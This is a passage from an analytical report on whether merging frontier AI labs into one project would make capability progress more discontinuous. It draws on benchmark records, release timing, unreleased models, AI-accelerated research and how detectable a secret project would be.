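| Several labs, but one so far ahead that only its two yearly releases count | 15 points | 6 months | 7.5 points |
| One project, eight releases a year | 15 points | 6.5 weeks | 1.9 points |
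| One project, one release a year | 15 points | 12 months | 15 points |
| One project at half the pace, one release a year | 7.5 points | 12 months | 7.5 points |
| One project at twice the pace, one release a year | 30 points | 12 months | 30 points |

Several firms make visible progress smoother only if they have similarly capable models and release them at different times. Progress in a market with one dominant lab can look as discontinuous from outside as progress from a single project that works at half the speed and publishes once a year.

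The interval between releases sets the size of the steps, and the delay before each release sets the internal lead. A project could test every model for six months and still release one every six and a half weeks, because the tests would overlap. The public would see steps of 1.9 points, but the project would always be at least 7.5 points ahead of what it had published. A law meant to keep both the steps and the lead small would therefore need to limit both the interval and the delay.

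A rival outside the project could make the jump smaller. Suppose an American project releases once a year, while a Chinese lab six to seven months behind, as ChinaTalk estimates, publishes steadily. After about six and a half months, the lab passes the project's last public model and begins to advance the public frontier itself. By the project's next release, the lab is about 8 points behind the new model, so the public sees a jump of about 8 points instead of 15. But if the project's secrecy roughly doubled the lab's lag, as ChinaTalk's figures suggest it might, the jump would be the full 15 points, as it always would be under a worldwide monopoly.

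The effects of pooling chips and withholding releases are additive. If a new project pooled the five labs' chips and released nothing for a year, its first model would be about 23 points better than the last public one. Two-thirds of that gap would come from the year without releases and one-third from the pooled chips.

### Pooled chips and AI that does AI research

These calculations assume that chips are used only for training. Pooled chips could also run more AI researchers and more of their experiments, which might produce better models and, in turn, better AI researchers. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the case where AI does all the work of improving AI software. This feedback loop then speeds up, even with a fixed stock of chips, if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency.

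Cunningham and colleagues extend the idea to research that AI only partly automates. They multiply three quantities: how much more efficient methods become for a given increase in research effort, how much a more capable AI adds to research effort, and how much capability rises when methods improve. If the product is above one, progress accelerates even if the developer adds no chips or staff.

They set the return on research effort at about one, because effort and efficiency have both been tripling each year. Capability rises 6.5 ECI points each time methods become 2.7 times as efficient, so the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. To see how close the companies are, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the evidence did not clearly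 show any speed-up, so productivity rose about 9% per point. A self-sustaining loop would have required those 16 points to make researchers about twelve times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think that the engineers' fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the effect per point is growing. In a note published by METR (2026), a group that measures what AI systems can do, two of them called the calibration very loose and wrote that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

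On the same numbers, the loop would eventually enlarge the pooling step from 8 points to about 20. At 9% a point, the loop has a strength of about 0.6, where 1 is self-sustaining. The 8 points from pooled chips would speed up research enough to add nearly 5 more, which would add nearly 3 more, and so on, though the later gains would take years to arrive. If the strength were 0.9, the same 8 points would eventually lead to 80. A merger could therefore have a much larger effect late in the automation of AI research than it would now, but it would make the curve steeper rather than cause a single leap.

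More chips alone might not change the strength of the self-improvement loop. In the simplest model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), more compute speeds up progress without moving the system closer to the point where gains amplify themselves. Sharing improvements can move it closer, and Burtsev shows that a group of labs can pass that point together when no single lab would.

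This gives a merger another way to change how the frontier advances. Suppose each of four labs gets feedback of strength 0.3 from its own improvements and 0.1 from those of each rival, through publications, released models and staff who change jobs. The strength for the group is then 0.6. If a merger let every team use the others' improvements as easily as its own, the strength would be 1.2, above the threshold. These values are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

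Even above the threshold, chips could not make the loop arbitrarily fast, because an improvement speeds up research only after it reaches a working successor model. In Burtsev's model, with a strength of 1.2 and a six-month development cycle, an extra gain can grow by at most 20% every six months, or 44% a year. Berg and Ho make a similar point about experiments that have to wait for each other. Research also becomes harder as the easy improvements run out, which can end the acceleration.

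The acceleration might also affect only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some algorithms than others, which would cause "growth spurts". If training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI cuts the computing for one of them to almost nothing, the total only halves. That is equivalent to a gain of about 4.5 ECI points, and then progress stalls until AI can improve the other process.

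### What would slow a merged project down

The pooling step equals about six and a half months of progress, so Forethought's two brakes, bureaucracy and the loss of independent ideas, would have to delay research by that much to cancel it. Halting research for that long while the merged project moved staff and rewrote software for different kinds of chip would do so. A lasting slowdown from 15 points a year to 12 would cancel the gain in less than three years.

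Bureaucracy would also weaken the feedback loop. Burtsev's model includes the share of improvements that get through testing, review and security checks into the next system. If a merged project with a loop strength of 1.2 lost a quarter of its improvements at these steps, the strength would fall to 0.9, below the threshold. Slower approvals would also lengthen the development cycle, so each gain would take longer to produce the next.

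Some researchers might leave because they don't want to work for the government or can't get security clearance. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training a model. In their framework, an input's share of spending measures its weight in research, so losing a quarter of the staff would cut research effort by about 9%. This assumes researchers are interchangeable. The loss would be far greater if those who left included the few people who know how to run the largest training runs.

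Losing independent research bets would affect both the speed and the smoothness of progress. Suppose four labs start each year at the same level because they copy one another, and a typical lab gains 13 points a year, with a standard deviation of 2. The best of the four gains about 15 on average. A merged project run about as well as a typical lab would gain 13, before counting its extra chips. Its yearly gains would also vary about 40% more than those of the best of four, because a good year at one lab could no longer make up for a bad year at another.

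New methods would also arrive later. If each lab has a one-in-five chance each year of trying an unfashionable idea that turns out to work, then on average the first of four labs will do so after 1.7 years, and a single lab will do so after five. By then, the single lab will probably have far more chips to scale up the idea.

The project could avoid much of this by keeping several teams with their own chips and the freedom to disagree, but it would lose the advantage of pooling. If it divided the five labs' chips equally among four independent teams, each would have the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, fewer than OpenAI had on its own.

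## Observed progress at the AI frontier with several competing labs

The four evenly spaced labs in the last section were hypothetical. Real labs release a model when it is ready, or when a rival is about to release one. The ECI records how the public frontier has moved since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If competition keeps progress smooth, it should show small, frequent steps, and no developer should stay far ahead for long.

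The table lists the models that beat every earlier score when they came out, using data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The steps come from unrounded scores.

| Released | Model | Developer | Score | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 | |
| Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 | 0.3 |
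| Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 | 1.1 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 | 1.2 |
| Sep 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| Jun 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 | 0.5 |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 2.5 |
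| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.1 | 2.8 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 2.0 |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 1.2 |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 | 2.3 |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 3.2 |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 0.8 |

The 17 steps after GPT-4 average 2.1 points, or about eight weeks of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The two largest came one after the other in late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. No other step in the table exceeds 3.2 points.

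Since then, the records have stayed close to a straight line. Of the 13 record-setting models from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, o1 was furthest above Epoch's trend line, by about 1.7 points, or six weeks of progress. Epoch fitted the line to these same models, so they were bound to lie fairly near it, but a leap worth a year of progress would still stand out.

Leads have also been short. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for 352 days and that no model since has led for more than 98. The median lead is about seven weeks. Some changes in the lead are too small to mean much, because Epoch counts any rise in its best estimate and revises old scores as new benchmarks arrive. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in Epoch's summer figures but 0.8 points behind by September.

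The starting date also makes progress look smoother. Epoch's public index doesn't score models from before 2023, so the step up to GPT-4 is missing. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's cheaper model at the time, scored about 113, which was 13 points below GPT-4. If the best model before GPT-4 was about that good, the largest jump of the period came just before the table begins, when several companies were already competing.

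### GPT-4's year alone at the top

For most of 2023, OpenAI was somewhat like a single centralized project. The best model from any other company that year, Anthropic's Claude Instant, scored about 121, five points behind GPT-4. If developers without close rivals save up their improvements, we would expect OpenAI to have gone a long time without releasing a better model and then released a much better one.

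OpenAI took almost 13 months to beat GPT-4's score, and then only by 1.4 points. Its next large gain came five months later with o1-mini, after Anthropic had overtaken it twice. OpenAI therefore seems more likely to have progressed slowly during its year without rivals than to have built up unreleased progress. This is only one case, though, and the size of GPT-4's lead is uncertain because Epoch's 90% interval for its score runs from about 121 to 130.

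### One company set most of the records

Only nine of the 17 new records in the table above moved the lead to a different company. In the other eight, OpenAI beat its own record. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* therefore overstates the rivalry when it reports that the lead has "changed hands 17 times" since February 2024. OpenAI led for about 80% of the time between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, including three spells of six to seven months. Google never led for longer than 23 days.

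OpenAI set three records in eleven weeks between February and April 2026. It may have released so often because it feared losing the lead, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored only 1.2 points lower, on the same day as the first of the three. It cannot have been reacting to an actual loss of the lead, because no other lab passed it between those records.

A rough experiment with Epoch's data is to keep only one developer's models and see how the frontier would have looked.

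| Models counted | New records | Average step | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies, from GPT-4 | 17 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| OpenAI only, from GPT-4 | 13 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Anthropic only, from Claude 3 Opus | 11 | 3.3 | 7.5 |

One company's customers would have seen somewhat larger steps, but much smaller ones than the 15-point annual jump in the earlier example of a project that releases once a year. Most of the smoothness came from each company's own release schedule. Rivals also fill the gaps between a company's releases, and in the experiment this effect is roughly a fifth of the average step for OpenAI. Rivals may also make the company release more often, which the experiment cannot measure because OpenAI chose its dates with competitors close behind.

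### Reasoning models, and how long rivals took to match them

The two biggest steps in the table are the best available evidence that one competing lab can move the frontier abruptly. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 17 December. The public frontier rose from 130 to almost 143 in six months, after rising less than 4 points in the previous 15 months.

Whether o1 was a discontinuity depends on which trend it is compared with, as AI Impacts warned. Models without reasoning improved by about 6 points a year, and o1 was about 8 points above that line when it came out, equal to about 16 months of progress at that rate. Epoch drew that line with hindsight. Someone who drew a line from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the summer of 2024 would have expected only 3 points a year, which would make o1 more than three and a half years early. Even that is smaller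 than the roughly five-year jump in computer chess.

Progress also did not return to its old trend of 6 points a year. Reasoning models started a steeper trend of 14 points a year, and a single company's new method seems to have caused the change. At least on a small scale, this fits Yudkowsky's picture of a method that nobody else was pushing hard enough.

Rivals took just over four months to match o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024, and a little over three to match o1, released that December. When o1 came out, the best model from any other company was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 7.5 points behind. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which passed o1-preview and o1-mini and came within 3 points of o1. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of o1 in February, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it in late March.

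OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, about three weeks after Google took the lead. The timing suggests that a rival's success can lead a lab to release a model sooner, but OpenAI may simply have finished o3 then.

Competition probably made the jump smaller but didn't prevent it. OpenAI released an early preview in September instead of waiting for the finished o1. If it had skipped that release and had no competitors, its customers would have gone straight from GPT-4o to o1, a jump of about 13 points. The early release also showed every other lab that the approach worked, which a secret project would not have done.

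### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws without human help. It was also the first model to complete a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which an attacker must work through a simulated computer network in 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, completed the same test within weeks.

A test of this kind can turn gradual improvement into a sudden first success. If the steps are equally hard and each must be done right on the first try, a model that succeeds at 90% of steps finishes the whole range about 3% of the time. A model that succeeds at 95% of steps finishes it 19% of the time, and one that succeeds at 98% finishes it 52% of the time. A real attacker can retry failed steps, so actual completion rates rise more gradually, but two labs whose models were both improving steadily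 could easily get their first success within weeks of each other.

The threshold may still be real. An intruder who stops at step 31 may get nothing of value, so the damage a model can do might rise abruptly while its skill rises gradually, as Yudkowsky argued about precursors in general.

Disclosures of software flaws outside the laboratory also rose abruptly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that 21 notable organizations had disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given the model to partner organizations before the public could use it, so they could fix what it found. The number of disclosures depends on how many people are looking and with what tools, so it reflects the technology's spread as well as its ability. On the ECI, by contrast, Claude Fable 5, the public model from the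 same family, moved the frontier by less than a point in June.

OpenAI matched Anthropic quickly, which is good evidence that Anthropic had no secret that others lacked. It also implies that merging the two companies would not have changed the date of the first success by much. But a merged project would not have faced competition from GPT-5.5 while deciding how long to withhold Mythos Preview.

### Leaps on single tests

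Scores on some benchmarks rose far more abruptly in 2026 than the ECI did. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the test, and its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best model at the test's March launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, or 99.9% with different software around it.

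Scores also rose quickly on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI runs. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Progress was slower on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where frontier models gained 30 percentage points in a year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

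These leaps are compatible with steady gains in ability. If the tasks in a test are all about equally hard, models fail nearly all of them until they come close to the required level and then pass most of them soon after. A simple S-shaped curve shows how far this goes:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.45 × (ECI − 164)))

| Model | ECI | Score from the curve | Actual ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 2% | 0.5% |
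| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 25% | 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 71% | 62.7% |

The index score used here for Astra is the one Lee gave at release in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. An 11-point rise on the index is enough to produce most of the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores from nearly zero to nearly two-thirds. This is a weak test, since a curve with two adjustable parameters can easily come close to three points, and the index is itself an average of benchmark results. But it does mean that the ARC-AGI-3 scores alone are poor evidence of a jump in general ability.

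Another part comes from the harness, the software that passes the task to the model and manages what it remembers, among other things. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the same model at the same time, but they differ by 37 points, which is more than the 32.5 points between Astra's lower score and Opus 5's 30%. The higher score, 99.9%, used memory-management features that OpenAI had designed, and ARC Prize uses the lower score for comparisons with other models. Comparing Opus 5 with Astra's higher score instead would make the gain look more than twice as large.

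Changes to the test itself can have a similar effect. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the 5% and 97.6% scores come from different versions. Correcting a wrong answer key can raise scores without any improvement in the models, because even a perfect solver loses marks when the key is wrong. The corrections could not explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%, since wrong answers could not plausibly hide 90% of a model's ability, but they could account for some of the steepness near the end.

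A single model's gains can be uneven. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, against 65.7% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is an ordinary improvement, yet Astra more than doubled the best comparable score on ARC-AGI-3. Lee also found uneven results on the index, where Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

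Competition might keep the overall frontier smooth partly because different labs lead in different skills. A customer who could buy from only one lab would have had worse mathematics or worse programming that month. A state project might also neglect some abilities, whereas companies can currently win customers by doing better where a competitor's model is weak.

Claude Fable 5.2's jump on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, is harder to explain away. The model, which Anthropic released in November, scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 ten weeks earlier and 29.8% for Astra. The earlier scores were not close to zero, so the models were already past the bottom of an S-shaped curve. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model improved even on robot tasks that Anthropic never explicitly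 trained it to do. If that is right, a general improvement produced a large jump in a skill that nobody was aiming at, and competition didn't smooth it out. However, that claim is Anthropic's account of its own model, and RoboDojo is a simulation.

### The November 2026 record

Fable 5.2 also scored 174 on the ECI, beating Astra's previous high of 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The record had not risen by as much as 5 points in one step since o1.

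Epoch's trend line, drawn from models released before Astra, puts the expected frontier on 9 November at about 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is about 6 points above the line, or five months of progress, which puts it at the upper edge of that range. Part of this gap may come from a recent change in how Epoch calculates scores. Astra scored 166 at release but 169 after the change. If Fable 5.2 also gained 3 points from the change, it would be only about 3 points above the line, or two and a half months of progress. Bogaart and colleagues say that the new method did not notably change frontier scores, which would favour the 6-point figure.

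The paper raises the possibility that AI's growing role in AI research could accelerate progress in this way, but it calls the score "just one data point". A five-month jump is still much smaller than anything AI Impacts counted as a large discontinuity.

OpenAI responded eight days later, launching GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. In OpenAI's own tests, the model scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The comparison is not exact, because the leaderboard left out nine of the 122 tasks for Fable. As the cost difference shows, a new model can change what people can afford to do with AI much more than it changes the best score.

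Which company leads also depends on the index used. Before Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis's index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, while Astra led Epoch's. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra and Fable 5.1 equally, while Epoch scored Astra 2 points higher. Gaps of that size between the leading labs are no larger than the disagreement between two reasonable ways of measuring them.

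These scores also don't translate directly into useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. A jump on the index in late 2026 could therefore mean only a small change in what work a business can hand over to AI.

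### How far behind the followers are

All the records in the table belong to three American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The average is close to ChinaTalk's figure. The range matters more for a merger of the American labs, because the merged project's nearest rival would be Chinese and its lead could vary as widely.

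Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also trail the leading models, and many of them are Chinese. Since January 2026, the best of them have been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI. At the recent rate of progress, 8 points would take nearly seven months, so a safer estimate of the lag is four to seven months.

If a single project stopped releasing anything, these models would pass its last public one after about that long, much like the Chinese lab in the earlier example.

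Particular dangerous abilities can spread on about the same schedule. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that had not yet reached users, which is easier than finding unknown flaws, as Mythos Preview had done. But the report came only seven months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too risky to release widely.

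### Rivalry or shared inputs

Nobody can compare this record with one from a world where a single developer did all the work. The labs also have much in common, some of which might make progress smooth even without competition.

Chips are the clearest example. Every lab depends on the same few suppliers, and Bogaart and colleagues report that worldwide additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If capability mostly follows compute, the frontier would rise steadily as chips were delivered, whether five companies shared them or one project had them all. Two of Epoch's findings fit this explanation. The trend has stayed nearly straight while the leading company changed, and OpenAI kept to the trend during the long periods when no other company had overtaken it.

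Staff and published papers carry ideas from one lab to another, so a new method reaches the followers in months, as it did with reasoning models. This keeps the leader's advantage small, but the frontier can still advance in large steps, because the first lab to use a new method can jump ahead.

A merged project would keep the chip supply and most of the staff, but its customers could no longer switch to a competitor. To learn how much of the smoothness of past progress would remain, we would need to observe a frontier developer without close competitors for several years. The closest case was the year after GPT-4, when the public frontier did not advance. The record also excludes systems that labs had built but not released.

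## Unreleased models and how well a large project could be hidden

Outsiders learn about an unreleased model when its developer, an evaluator or a journalist discloses it. There were enough such disclosures in 2026 to give a rough idea of how far OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal models were ahead of their released ones. Much less is public about Google DeepMind and the Chinese labs.

### The lead in months

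The table compares the date by which a developer had a model with the date outsiders got it. Developers rarely say when they finished a model, so several leads are minimums, counted from the first public mention.

| Model | Developer had it by | Outsiders got it | Internal lead | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 2026 | April (partners), June (public) | 2 to 4 months | Fairly high, but the dates are Anthropic's own |
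| Anthropic's "Model 2" | July | Not by 5 November | At least 3 months | Fairly high |
| Anthropic's "Model 3" | August or September | Not by 5 November | At least 1 to 3 months | Fairly high |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | 3 September | At least 4 weeks | High as a minimum, unknown above it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November | At least 7 weeks | Moderate |
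| OpenAI's mathematics model | September | 17 November at the earliest | At least 7 to 11 weeks | Low |

The dates for Anthropic's numbered models come from The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which summarizes an investigation by METR. One of them, "Model 4," finished training in September or October. METR also found a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released, so a lab can train a model without ever releasing it.

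The count for Astra starts when OpenAI said it could not rule out a critical cybersecurity risk from the coming model, as reported in Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI then gave some organizations access and promised access to paying users within days. The GPT-6.1 Astra entry is based on Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), and OpenAI may have had the model for months by then.

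The mathematics model is the hardest to put a date on. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had already used that model in September for a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. GPT-6.2 Astra may be the same model with further training. If it isn't, the lead was still growing at the end of November.

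At the old pace of 15 ECI points a year, a lead of one to four months equaled about 1 to 5 points. It equals up to twice that if a lab's internal models now improve twice as fast, as METR concluded Anthropic's do.

Competitors can catch up with an unreleased model before its developer releases it. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that Mythos Preview scored about 161 on the company's version of the ECI. If the model was already that good in February, it was about 5 points ahead of the best public model. GPT-5.4 Pro cut the gap to about 2.5 points in March, and GPT-5.5 Pro closed it in April, more than a month before Anthropic's public release. Anthropic's scores and Epoch's are not directly comparable, so these gaps are rough estimates, but GPT-5.5 also matched Mythos Preview on the UK government's simulated network attack.

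### Progress that public models did not reveal

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of a lab's unreleased work. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's data and staff, and estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

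The unreleased models make it much harder to defend the view that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise not changed. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue for that view.

The philosopher Toby Ord still defends a version of it. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Ord argues Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain, and that without this gain the pace increased only about 1.4 times. Ord's figure falls within METR's overall estimate of a speed-up of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

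Anthropic's researchers also get to use a better model before anyone else does. In informal polls and interviews, staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the doubling is more informative than the 12x figure.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

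On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki 2026). Labs normally keep this measurement secret.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how well it predicts the tokens that actually come next. If the model gave the actual tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then:

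log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is *e* raised to the average log-perplexity. A model that always spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens, including the correct one, has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. A model that gives one actual token a probability of 80% and the next actual token 20% has an average log-perplexity of 0.92, or a perplexity of 2.5, which is about GPT-4's level on OpenAI's test. The test used code that OpenAI wrote for its own use and kept out of training.

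| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity (assuming natural logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.82 | 2.3 |
| The OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The figures cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Later training, including the kind that produced reasoning models, improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity.

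Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. They left out OpenAI's newest unreleased model, which scored better than GPT-6.2. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 five days before publishing the chart.

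At the new rate, log-perplexity fell by about 0.12 between February and late November, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. By AI Impacts' method, extending the old trend would give a discontinuity of nearly five years, about as large as the one in computer chess. But OpenAI released several models with intermediate scores in those months, so progress looked much more like the steep but unbroken curve from the start of the report than like the jump.

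thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, the best ECI score rose by 29 points, largely because of reasoning models and other work after pretraining. OpenAI's overall progress was therefore smoother than its progress in pretraining. Advances in one area could offset a stall in another within a single project as easily as between rivals, though this would be less likely if the project's managers put everyone on the same method.

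The steep fall might be partly measurement error. Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges it had little test data. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the scores. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the steepening mainly to long-term research and spending on compute, and only partly to AI doing the research.

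New abilities can appear suddenly even when perplexity falls gradually. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when a model at about 0.76 "started producing groundbreaking results". He does not know what abilities will appear at 0.70, and at the recent rate OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months.

Outsiders learned about the change of pace nine months after it began, even though they could use most of the models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes such figures as closely guarded trade secrets. Competition gives companies a reason to sell their models, but also to hide measurements that would reveal their rate of progress to rivals.

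### Labs that raise money without selling products

Christiano's argument assumes that a developer sells each useful system straight away because waiting would let someone else take the profit. Some investors now fund developers while they wait. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 new research companies, or "neolabs", founded within two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, but fewer than 35% had a commercial product, and only just over half had published any code.

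The best-known is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded in June 2024. It has raised a reported $8 billion and says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". If it released nothing before reaching that goal, its first release would be a larger jump in capability than any before it.

These companies show that competition does not force every developer to disclose its progress. They are weaker evidence that one of them could secretly overtake the leaders. The 29 neolabs together raised less than OpenAI spent in 2025. Zitron (2026) puts that spending at $34 billion in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. No neolab model has set a record on the ECI, but Epoch can score only the models it can test. Like the neolabs, a government project would not need customers, and it would have a much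 larger budget.

### Hiding a project and hiding its ability

A merged national project could not hide its existence. At the ratio of power to chips The Decoder reported, the chips that the five leading American labs had at the end of 2025 need more than 4 gigawatts, over half of New York City's average use. Satellites, which did not exist during the Manhattan Project, can photograph data centres, their power stations and their cooling equipment. The chips come from a few suppliers, most of their owners are listed companies that report their spending, and hundreds of millions of customers would notice if their AI service changed hands.

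A smaller secret project would be much harder to find. A project with the equivalent of half a million H100s would be smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch's estimate of Google DeepMind's compute alone. If its methods were as good, it would be only about 8 ECI points, or half a year, behind a lab with OpenAI's compute, using the earlier conversion. This matters most for an international monopoly, which would have to be sure that nobody was running a rival project.

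Visible signs reveal much less about ability. A photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether the chips are serving customers, running small experiments or training one very large model. By the earlier estimates, how the chips are used could nearly double a project's gain from pooling the labs' chips.

Even if observers knew exactly how many chips a secret project had, they might also be uncertain whether its methods were becoming three times or six times as efficient each year. After two years, the faster rate would give the project four times as much effective compute as the slower one, a difference of 9 points, or about seven months of progress.

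Anthropic's record suggests the problem is real. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's acceleration. An outsider who had counted Anthropic's chips and projected its old trend would have underestimated a year's progress by about 14 points, nearly a full year's gain at the old rate.

### Leaks and espionage

Outsiders can learn more about a project from documents and people than from its buildings. Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified, and the press reported within weeks that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The accounts are evidence of scale, but the GPT-6.1 story revealed something about the model's ability because it included the reason for shelving it.

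The chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of people who know the secret. If we assume each of them has a 1-in-10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, a project in which 500 people know its best model's scores has a 5% chance of a leak that year. With 5,000 people, the chance is 39% in one year and 78% over three. A secretive project would therefore tell most of its staff as little as possible, which would slow its research because fewer people could build on each result.

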